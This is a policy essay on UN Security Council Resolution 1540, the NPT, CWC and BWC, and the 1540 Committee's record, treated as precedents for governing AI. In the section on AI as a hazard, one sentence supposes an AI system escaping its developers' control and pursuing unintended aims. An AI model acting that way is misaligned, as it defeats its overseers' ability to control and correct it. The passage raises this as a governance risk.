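# UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and other instruments covering all weapons of mass destruction, as precedents for AI

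## The weapons treaties and the gap between them

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, obliges every UN member state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists, smugglers and other private actors. Governments usually call these three kinds of weapon weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Each kind has its own treaty with its own members, and some of the treaties have their own agency. Resolution 1540 is the best known of a few instruments that cover all three. Others are the Global Partnership, through which the G7 countries and their partners pay for work to secure dangerous materials; the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led arrangement for stopping suspect shipments; the supplier groups, in which exporting states informally agree on lists of goods to control; and the inspection bodies that the UN sent to Iraq. Artificial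 intelligence also cuts across the existing treaties, so these instruments are an obvious place to look for a model.

In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Resolution 1540 names only the nuclear, chemical and biological kinds. Even these differ enormously in their effects. One nuclear warhead can destroy a city, most chemical attacks have killed far fewer people than that would, and a contagious pathogen could in principle spread well beyond where it was released. They are grouped together mostly because of a political judgement that the proliferation of any of them endangers everybody.

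### Three treaties, written for states

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Those five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and accepts safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all its peaceful nuclear work. Safeguards resemble an audit: the state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, check it against the books and leave cameras and seals behind. In June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force. Of these, 144 had also accepted an additional protocol,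 which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. But at the end of 2024, 15 states with little nuclear material still relied on an old form of exemption so generous that the IAEA draws no conclusions about them. Inspectors can also lose access altogether, as in Iran, where the agency stopped all field inspections in February 2026 because of the military conflict. By June, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, the agency's Director General told its governing board (IAEA (2026)).

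The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), open for signature from 1993 and in force since 1997, has no privileged class of members. Every party must destroy any chemical weapons it has and never make, stockpile or use them. The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects military sites and ordinary chemical plants. It sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, according to the danger they pose and the extent of their peaceful use, and members must declare facilities that handle them above set quantities. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, though no member did so in the convention's first quarter-century. The ban also covers any unlisted toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose, so it applies to newly invented poisons from the start.

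The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapon, but it has the weakest institutions of the three treaties. It had 189 members in September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025), but it has no international organisation to carry it out, and so no inspectors. The Unit is a small office in Geneva, and members agreed to increase its staff from three to four. A state that suspects a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate, but an ally of the accused state may be able to veto the investigation. Members are also supposed to send each other yearly reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, but no more than 113 had done so in any year up to September 2025.

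Negotiators tried during the 1990s to add a binding verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the talks halted in 2001. A working group of the members has been trying again since 2023, and its seven topics include compliance and verification, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group works by consensus and has scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie acknowledges that the convention lacks formal verification. He notes that biological weapons did not become widespread over the past half-century, despite many commentators' fears, and thinks the BWC had a major part in that. It is hard to establish how large a part, because armies also had their own reasons to distrust a weapon that drifts with the wind.

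All three treaties bind only the states that join them. India, Israel and Pakistan are not parties to the NPT, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) notes. A member may leave the NPT on three months' notice. Israel has not signed the BWC, and Egypt has signed but not ratified it. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes the result as a patchwork of differing memberships and provisions.

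The treaties also assume that states are the ones who build such weapons. Christer Ahlström, a lawyer writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that their drafters wanted above all to stop weapons spreading among states, and that the treaties, with the possible exception of the CWC, are not equipped to deal with anybody else (Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*). He makes that exception because Article VII of the CWC obliges members to pass criminal laws against private individuals who acquire or use chemical weapons. Article IV of the BWC imposes a similar but vaguer duty to "prohibit and prevent". The NPT has no equivalent. Its Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon States to transfer a weapon to any recipient, which would include a terrorist group, but no article requires governments to make it a crime for a private firm to sell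 centrifuge parts.

### A sect and a salesman

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The sect had made the sarin itself at its compound near Mount Fuji, and had used sarin in Matsumoto the year before. It had also tried and failed to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin.

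No government was behind any of this. Japan had signed the CWC in 1993, but the convention was still two years from entering into force, and Japan had no statute aimed at the private manufacture of nerve agents until parliament passed one that April. A working CWC would therefore have closed part of the legal gap. But Japan had belonged to the BWC since 1982 and had a law to carry it out, and the sect still pursued biological weapons. A prohibition does little against a group whose purchases and laboratories nobody is watching, so controls on materials matter as well as criminal law.

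The second case involves a seller, Abdul Qadeer Khan. A central figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, he ran a private network that supplied equipment and designs for enriching uranium, the step that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, taken further, into bomb material. His customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network used workshops and trading companies in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia and intermediaries in Dubai. It collapsed in October 2003, when Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

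Khan's customers were states, so this was partly the old problem of governments breaking their promises under the NPT. The suppliers posed a new problem, because Pakistan had never joined the treaty and the countries where the middlemen worked had no clear duty under it to police them. Ahlström notes that private actors had until then been seen as possible buyers, and that the affair raised the worry that they could also be sellers. Khan said he had acted alone, but many outsiders doubted it. This matters legally because Resolution 1540 defines a non-State actor as one without the lawful authority of any state for the activity in question, and an official who sells with his government's approval would fall outside that definition.

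Amending the treaties could in theory have dealt with both cases. But under Article VIII of the NPT, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon States and every party then on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Ahlström thought that amending the NPT or the BWC risked long and politically complicated negotiations, and later experience supports his view. The conference that reviews the NPT every few years ended in May 2026 without an agreed text, for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames deadlock over a single regional issue, Iran. Agreement on new treaty duties therefore seems a long way off.

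### What Chapter VII lets the Council do

The Security Council has a faster route. Nine of its fifteen members can pass a resolution if none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes it. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. States don't need to sign or ratify anything, so a decision binds even those that have refused every weapons treaty.

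Chapter VII of the Charter contains the Council's strongest powers. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, or authorise force under Article 42. States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but when it "calls upon" them to act, it is generally urging them. The Charter's rule against UN intervention in a state's domestic affairs does not apply to enforcement measures under this chapter.

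The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and Article 41 gives examples of measures without limiting the Council to them. In the 1990s the Council used this freedom to create a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia, a measure that Article 41 does not mention, and the court's appeal judges upheld its creation in the Tadić case of 1995. Until 2001 the Council had mostly used Chapter VII to respond to particular crises. In Resolution 1540 it used the chapter against a general danger, the spread of WMD anywhere. Some lawyers hold that the Council may act only on specific situations. Ahlström answers that this limit comes more from the Council's past habits than from the wording of Article 39. That seems the better reading of the text, though it leaves open whether the Council is wise to make law this way. Paragraph 5 of the UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution 1540*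 (2004) avoids displacing the treaties by preserving the parties' rights and duties and the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW.

The Council depends on some 190 governments to carry out binding duties such as passing and enforcing a law. Many of them are short of trained officials, and the Council also relies on whatever pressure the permanent members are willing to apply.

### AI as a tool and AI as a hazard

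Diplomats already discuss AI in weapons treaty meetings, mainly in connection with biology. According to CBW Events, the chair of the BWC working group, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, opened its August 2026 session by citing recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned that governance might fall behind. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, also includes AI-enabled risks among the threats that efforts to strengthen the convention must cover.

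Three terms from the AI field recur in this debate. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. Model weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Unlike uranium, the weights can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place. Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from a model over what they could do without it, and how much of it current models provide is an empirical question. A correct explanation of how sarin works gives a trained chemist no uplift, and may give very little to a novice who could find the same explanation in a library, while patient help with a failing laboratory step could give either of them a good deal.

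When AI helps someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, the danger still comes from the weapon, which existing law already forbids. The model's role is roughly that of Khan's suppliers or a hired chemist. The BWC covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a state that builds an AI-designed virus as a weapon breaks the convention, as does one that grows anthrax for the same purpose. It is unclear how the law treats the help itself, and what duties fall on the company that trained the model or the state where it operates.

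AI may also be a hazard when no such weapon is involved. A system might attack computer networks on a large scale, or escape its developers' control and pursue aims they never intended. None of the three treaties covers these cases. The 1948 definition of WMD leaves room for future weapons, but a general-purpose model is not designed as a weapon, and including one would strain the definition. The Council would have to find that AI, or some way of building or using it, threatens the peace before it could order anything under Chapter VII. Some precautions, such as guarding model weights against theft, would help against both dangers, but their legal basis depends on which danger they address.

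This raises the questions of how the cross-weapon instruments divided the work with existing treaties and agencies, and whether the same arrangement would suit AI. Resolution 1540 concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so extending it could at most deal with AI that helps people make those weapons. Dealing with AI as a hazard in its own right would need a separate resolution.

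## What Resolution 1540 requires and how it was adopted

Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted on 28 April 2004, has a preamble and twelve numbered paragraphs. The first five paragraphs begin with "decides", which binds every UN member. Paragraphs 6 to 10 use milder verbs such as "recognizes" and "calls upon", and in the last two the Council says it will monitor progress and keep the subject on its agenda. The preamble imposes no duties, but it contains the finding, required by Chapter VII, that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery threatens international peace and security. Ahlström notes that this finding covers spread to governments as well as to private buyers.

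### The five binding paragraphs

Paragraph 1 forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-State actors who are trying to make, obtain, keep, move, pass on or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström interprets "support" to include money, dual-use goods and technology as well as the weapons themselves. The text does not specify whether a government must know what the recipient is planning to be in breach.

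Under paragraph 2, each state must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-State actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, moving or using such weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and finance. The paragraph mentions terrorism with the phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" but does not limit the ban to it, so the ban also covers a smuggler who works purely for profit. The paragraph does not use the word "criminal", but attempt and complicity are criminal-law concepts, and the American and British representatives both described the aim as criminalisation.

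Paragraph 3 covers the goods that go into a weapon, which the resolution calls "related materials". States must account for these goods and secure them in production, use, storage and transport, so that losses are noticed. They must also protect the goods physically and police their borders against trafficking and illicit brokering, in which a middleman arranges a sale between other parties. Paragraph 3(d) requires controls on exports, on goods passing through a port and on imported goods resold abroad. It also requires checks on the final user, controls on the financing and transport of such exports, and criminal or civil penalties.

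Unlike the first two paragraphs, paragraph 3 is not confined to non-State actors. Rules on brokering and trans-shipment are meant to catch middlemen like those in the Khan network, whose customers were governments. Paragraph 3 is also more expensive to implement than the first two. Ahlström thought that its demands could look totally unrealistic to many developing countries, because a statute achieves little without customs officers who can recognise a centrifuge part.

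Paragraph 4 sets up the 1540 Committee, made up of all the Council's members, to report to the Council on how states are carrying out the resolution. The paragraph limits the Committee's term to two years, but the Council has since extended it. The Council "decides" to create the Committee but only "calls upon" states to send it a first report within six months. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a short history by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes reporting as an obligation on all members, which is more than the wording supports.

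Under paragraph 5, the resolution cannot be interpreted in a way that conflicts with the three weapons treaties or changes the roles of the IAEA and the OPCW. Without this paragraph, a Council decision that conflicted with a weapons treaty would ordinarily prevail, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under any other agreement. The paragraph names no agency for biological weapons because the BWC has none.

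### Lists, assistance and cooperation

In the next five paragraphs, the Council urges states to act but does not order them to. In paragraph 6 it recognises that national control lists, which set out the goods that need a licence, are useful, and calls on states to develop them "when necessary". In paragraph 7 it invites states with the means to help those that lack laws, experience or money. This help is voluntary and is given in answer to specific requests.

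Paragraph 8 encourages states to promote the weapons treaties to which they belong, to pass the rules needed to comply with them, to cooperate through the IAEA, the OPCW and the BWC, and to inform industry and the public of their obligations. Paragraph 9 calls for dialogue. Paragraph 10 calls for joint action against illicit trafficking, provided it respects national and international law, though the United States had wanted the paragraph to go considerably further.

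### Three definitions and a university freezer

A footnote to the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) defines three terms:

- Means of delivery are "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" able to carry any of the three kinds of weapon, provided that they "are specially designed for such use".
- A non-State actor is an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" while carrying out activities "which come within the scope of this resolution".
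- Related materials are "materials, equipment and technology covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", along with any "included on national control lists", if they "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons or their means of delivery.

These definitions are hard to apply to a university laboratory that keeps a culture of the anthrax bacterium for vaccine research. South Africa's representative raised similar examples at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate six days before the vote. He said that because so many biological, chemical and nuclear materials are dual-use, the resolution could affect hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres. He wanted a clear list so that officials would know what to control.

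Whether the culture counts as a related material depends on the country. It does for members of the Australia Group, an informal supplier group that has anthrax on its common list. For a country outside the group with no list of its own, the answer is uncertain. The footnote does not identify the "relevant" treaties and arrangements, as Ahlström complains, and Pakistan's representative refused to accept that lists drawn up by closed groups could bind outsiders. There is a minimum for chemical and nuclear materials, because the CWC has its own lists of chemicals and IAEA safeguards apply to defined nuclear materials. The definition is weakest in biology, because the BWC bans agents according to their purpose and lists none. A state can also narrow its own duties to some extent, since "related materials" depends partly on national lists and paragraph 6 only encourages states to have them. "Technology"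 is even vaguer, and any attempt to apply the resolution to AI would depend heavily on that word.

It is not always clear whether the laboratory is a non-State actor. A public university with a licence to hold the culture acts under lawful authority, but a private laboratory in a country without a licensing law does work that is neither authorised nor forbidden. For most purposes this makes little difference. Paragraph 2 concerns biological weapons, and a culture for vaccine research is not a weapon. Paragraph 3 applies to related materials whoever holds them, and it requires the government to make sure that the laboratory keeps an inventory and locks the freezer.

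A state-employed technician who takes a vial home to grow anthrax for an attack is a non-State actor in doing so, because the definition depends on the activity and not on the employer.

If the technician then buys a crop sprayer or a hobby drone to spread the spores, it is not a means of delivery under the resolution, because it was not specially designed for that use. The plastic bags and sharpened umbrellas that Aum Shinrikyo used to release sarin would not qualify either. Iran's representative objected that the definition left out fighter aircraft, and Pakistan's asked who would judge what a missile was designed for. The gap probably matters little in practice, since the resolution still covers the agent itself, and the BWC and CWC already ban equipment designed to deliver biological and chemical weapons. Ahlström found that few existing systems other than nuclear ones fit the definition.

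### How strong a lock is "appropriate"?

In paragraphs 2 and 3, Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" laws, accounting measures, physical protection, border controls and export controls, but it defines neither word. Each government therefore has to decide how well to protect a store of anthrax. One might think a lock and a logbook are enough, while another might require background checks for everyone who enters the room.

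"Effective" implies a result, so a law that no one enforces would fail the test. "Appropriate" allows for a country's circumstances and can excuse many shortcomings. Ahlström concludes that the standard is essentially up to each state, and adds that the negotiators published no record that might help interpret it. Switzerland complained during the debate that terms like these were not precise enough. France's representative defended the approach, saying that the Council set the goals and left each state free to choose its penalties, regulations and practical measures.

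The resolution had to cover 191 countries with very different legal systems, so it probably had to be worded loosely, and the loose wording made it easier to vote for. It also means that nobody can cite an agreed standard when telling a government that its laws fall short.

### From Bush's speech to the vote

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2003. He asked the Security Council to call on all members to criminalise the spread of WMD, to enact strict export controls in line with international standards, and to secure sensitive materials within their borders. The criminalisation proposal roughly became paragraph 2, the proposal to secure materials roughly became the opening parts of paragraph 3, and the proposal on export controls became paragraph 3(d).

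The United States negotiated first with the other four permanent members. According to Reaching Critical Will, an American draft circulated among the five from December. During these talks, the Khan network was exposed and Khan confessed on television, which gave the American proposal an example that had not been public when Bush spoke. The Council's ten elected members joined the negotiations late. Germany's ambassador Gunter Pleuger, who presided over the Council that April, said at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) that the sponsors had spent six months on internal drafting and that the text had improved in the four weeks since.

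The sponsors then consulted quite widely. On 6 April they met the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Two days later Brazil circulated an alternative paper that avoided the term "non-proliferation" and referred instead to denying terrorists access to WMD. Brazil wanted to keep this new subject separate from the old dispute over the NPT, in which the nuclear-weapon States demand restraint from others and the others demand disarmament in return. The sponsors did not adopt the paper, though they accepted some later Brazilian amendments.

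Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland asked for an open debate, which took place on 22 April. More than a quarter of the UN's members wanted to speak, and Pleuger limited them to four minutes each. Almost all supported the aim, but many disliked how the Council was pursuing it. The representative of the Philippines, which became a sponsor, said that "those who are bound should be heard".

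The critics won several changes:

- China had a reference to interdiction, the stopping and searching of shipments, removed. According to Ahlström, the United States had sought authority to seize WMD in transit. In December 2002 Spanish forces had boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it sail on for want of a legal ground to take the cargo. Paragraph 10 gives no such authority.
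- Countries without nuclear weapons obtained a mention of disarmament in the preamble. South Africa, Iran and others thought it far too thin.
- The Committee's life grew from six months to two years. Canada and the European Union had argued that six months was impractical.
- Pakistan obtained the grouping of the binding paragraphs at the start and wording to show that no state had to join a treaty it had refused. It also welcomed the word "henceforth" in the preamble, which it took to mean that the resolution would not apply to past events. Less than three months after Khan's confession, that was no small point for Pakistan.

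The sponsors kept the reference to Chapter VII despite objections. Algeria and Brazil thought it unnecessary, because Article 25 already makes Council decisions binding, and suggested that it cover at most the first three paragraphs. Others feared that it would serve as a pretext for force. Britain's representative answered that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Spain's representative said the reference removed any doubt that the resolution was binding and sent a strong political message.

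France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the final draft, and all fifteen Council members voted for it on 28 April. According to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, the vote followed several months of debate and revision, even though few could object to the resolution's purpose.

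### The forerunner, Resolution 1373

The Council had used Chapter VII in this way once before. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. These duties had no end date. The Council also created a Counter-Terrorism Committee of all its members and called on states to report to it within 90 days. Resolution 1540 follows much the same plan, with a general duty to legislate, a committee of the whole Council and a round of national reports.

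Resolution 1373 had touched on the same subject. Germany's representative said it already required states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, and Russia's said it had noted the link between terrorism and illegal trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological materials. Mexico therefore worried that the new committee might duplicate the old one. But Resolution 1373 concerns terrorists, whereas Resolution 1540 covers anyone acting without a state's lawful authority and requires controls in warehouses, laboratories and customs posts.

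Resolution 1540 also had less existing law to build on than Resolution 1373. Much of Resolution 1373 came from a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism. The treaty was not yet in force, but governments had already negotiated the rules that the Council applied to all states. For parts of paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, especially the export controls, the nearest models were the guidelines of the supplier groups, which most countries had not helped write.

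Spain's representative saw the new resolution as a continuation of Resolution 1373 and found it hard to see why Chapter VII should apply to only one of them. India's representative, by contrast, said that reporting under Resolution 1373 and an earlier sanctions resolution had produced repetitive paperwork and burdensome bureaucracy without results to match. Another weakness of the comparison as a justification is that the Council was responding in 2001 to an attack that had just killed thousands of people, while in 2004 it was mostly trying to prevent one.

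### Was the Council entitled to make law?

In a 2005 article, *The Security Council as World Legislator*, the international lawyer Stefan Talmon argued that the Council could legislate, but only within limits set by its task of keeping the peace. He distinguished legislation by its general and abstract duties, which cover an indefinite number of cases, usually without a time limit. Resolution 1540 fits this description, because the duties in its paragraphs 1 to 3 have no expiry date, although its Committee had one.

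Several governments denied that the Council had any such power. Iran's representative argued that the Charter does not let the Council act as a global legislature and impose obligations on states that took no part in the process. Indonesia's representative held that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily. In the afternoon session, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Egypt's representative said that the Charter lets the Council monitor compliance with its provisions but gives it no legislative authority.

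India's representative was concerned about the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. If the Council both defined the rules and supervised them, he asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" He added that India would not accept outside norms that conflicted with its interests or constitution on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. Pakistan's representative questioned whether five countries that keep nuclear weapons and hold vetoes should oversee non-proliferation. He also disputed the resolution's legal basis, arguing that the danger from non-State actors might be real but was not imminent, and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. Mexico's representative worried about the precedent the resolution would set for other new issues on the world's agenda.

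Ahlström reports a narrower argument that some lawyers have made. Under the Charter, the Council and the General Assembly can only make recommendations on the general regulation of armaments, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that limits on a state's weapons bind it only if it has accepted them. This argument would be a serious obstacle to a resolution capping national arsenals. It has less force against one aimed at private actors and the goods they might steal or sell, particularly since paragraph 5 leaves states' treaty rights unchanged. Ahlström himself found nothing in the Charter that made the resolution manifestly unlawful.

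Supporters answered mainly that there was no time for a treaty. Britain's representative said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. Singapore's agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said that negotiations could take years. They were right that treaties are slow. Russia had proposed a convention against nuclear terrorism in 1997, but the General Assembly adopted it only in April 2005. It entered into force in 2007 and binds only the states that join it. But adopting Resolution 1540 quickly did not ensure that states would carry it out quickly. By April 2006, 62 of the UN's 191 members had still not sent a first report. Urgency is also an argument for a temporary measure. Switzerland's representative wanted the resolution to be provisional and open to review, and Algeria's wanted talks on a treaty to begin in parallel. No general treaty has followed, though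 a 2005 protocol on crimes at sea and a 2010 convention on civil aviation create offences involving all three kinds of weapon in those settings.

Most speakers agreed that there was a gap in the law. Even the Non-Aligned Movement, which had doubts about the draft, agreed that the resolution could help to fill it. Pakistan was the main exception, maintaining that the treaties already prescribed most of the necessary legislation. This overstated what the treaties cover, since the NPT has omissions and some states remain outside it. New Zealand's representative stressed that the resolution would bind those states too. But the need for a rule does not establish that the Council has the authority to make it. Parts of paragraph 3 also go beyond the gap most speakers had in mind. India's representative thought the Council should not prescribe norms on export controls at all, because rich countries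 had used such controls to deny technology to responsible countries.

The unanimous vote mattered a good deal politically, since Algeria, Brazil and Pakistan had all been critics, but their explanations of vote were guarded. Brazil still saw no need to put the whole text under Chapter VII, and Algeria accepted it as an exceptional step. Pakistan's representative, having just voted in favour, declared that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". A few minutes later, Spain's representative welcomed the consensus because the Council "is legislating for the entire international community". If the Charter does not give the Council a power, its fifteen members cannot create it by agreeing among themselves, and the other 176 UN member states had no vote.

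Some lawyers hold that states can accept a resolution that exceeded the Council's powers by acting on it. Ahlström used the rate of reporting as a rough measure of whether those 176 states had done so. By the deadline of 28 October 2004, 59 member states had reported. By comparison, 112 had reported under Resolution 1373 by the end of 2001, roughly three months after its adoption. These figures suggest that acceptance of Resolution 1540 was slow and incomplete, but they are a poor guide to governments' legal opinions. Most of the governments that had not reported were in developing countries, many of them in Africa and the Pacific, that already belonged to the weapons treaties. They more likely lacked staff than objected on constitutional grounds.

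Submitting a report is also weak evidence that a government accepts the Council's authority to legislate. A government may report to obtain technical help or avoid a quarrel with Washington and still believe that the Council overstepped. In February 2007 Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role, and Cuba about provisions it considered deliberately ambiguous. By then the dispute had lost much of its practical importance for this resolution. In 2009 the Council reaffirmed Resolution 1540 in Resolution 1887 and called on all states to carry it out in full. Governments had largely accepted the resolution in practice, but they had not necessarily agreed that the Council could legislate again on another subject.

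## The 1540 Committee's record since 2004

The 1540 Committee is responsible for turning Resolution 1540 into working national law, but it has no inspectors, no aid budget and no power to impose penalties. Its membership follows the Security Council's, so five of its fifteen members change every January. It works mostly with documents, collecting reports from governments and recording in a standard table which laws and controls each state has. It also puts governments that want help in touch with others that offer it.

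### Reports, the matrix and the experts

Governments begin by sending a national report on what they have done to carry out the resolution. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one by August 2025. The Committee had written to the other eight in June 2024, but the total was still 185 in March 2026. The Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) notes that 13 of the 17 states that had not reported in 2016 were in Africa.

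The Group of Experts then reviews the report and enters its findings in the matrix, which in 2016 had 332 cells for each state under paragraphs 2 and 3 of the resolution. One cell might show whether the law forbids private persons to acquire chemical weapons, and another whether anyone who does so faces a penalty. A working group of the Committee checks the draft, the state can comment, and the Committee then approves and publishes the matrix. The Council limited the Group to eight experts in 2011 and enlarged it to nine in 2012 because of the growing workload.

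National reports supply less of this information than they once did. Of the 430 reports received by April 2016, 77 per cent arrived in the first five years, and 63 states had never sent a second one. Liberia's latest report dates from 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN office that supports the Committee. The experts therefore now rely on official publications and on what governments tell other international organisations.

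Most of the experts' proposed activities need the Committee's approval under a "no-objection" procedure, in which a proposal takes effect unless a member objects. This approval is harder to get than approval in the Council itself, because even a single elected member, which has no veto in the Council, can stop an expert from attending a workshop.

Besides the reports, the Committee encourages each state to name a contact point, an official responsible for the resolution in that country, and to write a voluntary action plan. It also visits states that invite it. The number of contact points grew from 94 in April 2016 to 157 in March 2026. By November 2025, 39 states had submitted action plans, up from 23 at the time of the 2016 review. Costa Rica is preparing one. Germany funded Costa Rica's second workshop, in April 2026, which more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions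 attended. Much of the work is bringing these people together, because the resolution covers customs, public health, nuclear regulation and criminal law, and few countries have one ministry in charge of all four.

### From two years to 2032

The Committee's first term was two years, and the Council extended it by two years in 2006 and three in 2008. In April 2011 the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1977, which extended the term by ten years, to 25 April 2021, and ordered two comprehensive reviews of how states were carrying out Resolution 1540. The Committee finished the first review in December 2016. The second was due before the renewal, but the pandemic delayed it, so the Council extended the term twice for short periods. *Resolution 2622 (2022)*, the second of these extensions, kept the Committee in place until 30 November 2022. All fifteen members voted for it on 25 February 2022,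 the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The Council adopted Resolution 2663 on the last day of that extension. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reported that members reached consensus on extending the Committee's mandate for another ten years, to 30 November 2032. The resolution also requires another comprehensive review by December 2027.

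Long mandates spare the Committee a fight over its existence every two or three years, and, strikingly, the permanent members agreed on one in the autumn of 2022. But Committee members must also agree on a programme of work each year and on a new expert whenever a post falls vacant, and the disputes have shifted to these decisions.

### What the matrix counts

In the 2016 review, the Committee reported that its experts had found 30,632 of 64,076 possible measures across all member states, or 48 per cent, about seven percentage points more than in 2011. The average state had 93 measures in 2008, 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016. Western states had 85 per cent of the possible measures, Eastern Europe 80, Asia and the Pacific 41, Latin America and the Caribbean 39, and Africa 28.

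A background paper gave the 2022 review's figures as 61 per cent for nuclear, 58 for chemical and 50 for biological weapons, according to a statement to a review meeting by the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit (BWC ISU, 2022). A simple average of the three is about 56 per cent, and the same calculation for 2016 gives the official figure of 48. The rise of about eight points is progress on paper, though the two reviews may not have counted exactly the same matrix cells. South Korea's representative told the Council in 2025 that the Committee had last revised the matrix template in 2017.

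A filled cell means that the experts found a text, usually a law or regulation, that covers the point. It is decent evidence that the text exists, since the state has had a chance to correct the entry. It does not show that customs officers know about the law, that a prosecutor has ever used it, or that the freezer in a particular laboratory locks. The separate enforcement cells show that a state has adopted penalties or similar provisions, but not that it has applied them. No cell records whether a measure is "appropriate".

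An empty cell also does not prove that a state has no such law. The Committee warned in 2016 that the matrices might miss some measures. Some of that year's new entries came from laws passed before 2010 that earlier matrices had not shown, and some old entries had disappeared. This makes trends hard to interpret. The number of states with export control laws covering biological materials fell from 113 in 2011 to 103 in 2016, and the number with rules on brokering nuclear materials fell from 74 to 65. The experts had probably begun to read the laws more strictly, since ten governments are unlikely to have repealed their export laws on pathogens within five years. The Committee itself gave this explanation for a small drop in the measures for securing biological materials.

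The count also applies the same 332 cells to a small island state as to Germany, including those for nuclear material the island will never own. In 2016 the Committee suggested that it might be useful to take account of a state's industry and its place in world trade, but cautioned that a country that makes nothing sensitive can still be used to re-export sensitive goods. The Khan network used Dubai in this way.

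It is also hard to tell how much of the progress is due to the Committee. The number of states with measures against financing illicit trade in nuclear materials rose from 33 in 2011 to 109 in 2016. The Committee attributed these controls mainly to laws against money laundering and terrorist finance, which governments had strong reasons to pass anyway. It also noted that Africa's score rose ten points during a period of closer contact between the Committee and African governments. That contact may have helped, but states that start low have more easy gains available, and those with low scores in 2011 gained about 12 points on average, regardless of region.

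### Biological weapons lag behind, mainly in the storeroom

Biological measures lag in both reviews, but how far they lag depends on the duty. The table shows the percentage of possible measures that the experts found.

| Duty | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions on private actors (paragraph 2), 2016 | 61 | 74 | 62 | 66 |
| Accounting for and securing materials (3(a) and 3(b)), 2016 | 53 | 40 | 27 | 42 |
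| Border and export controls (3(c) and 3(d)), 2016 | 44 | 44 | 40 | 43 |
| All of these, 2016 | 51 | 50 | 42 | 48 |
| All of these, 2022 | 61 | 58 | 50 | about 56 |

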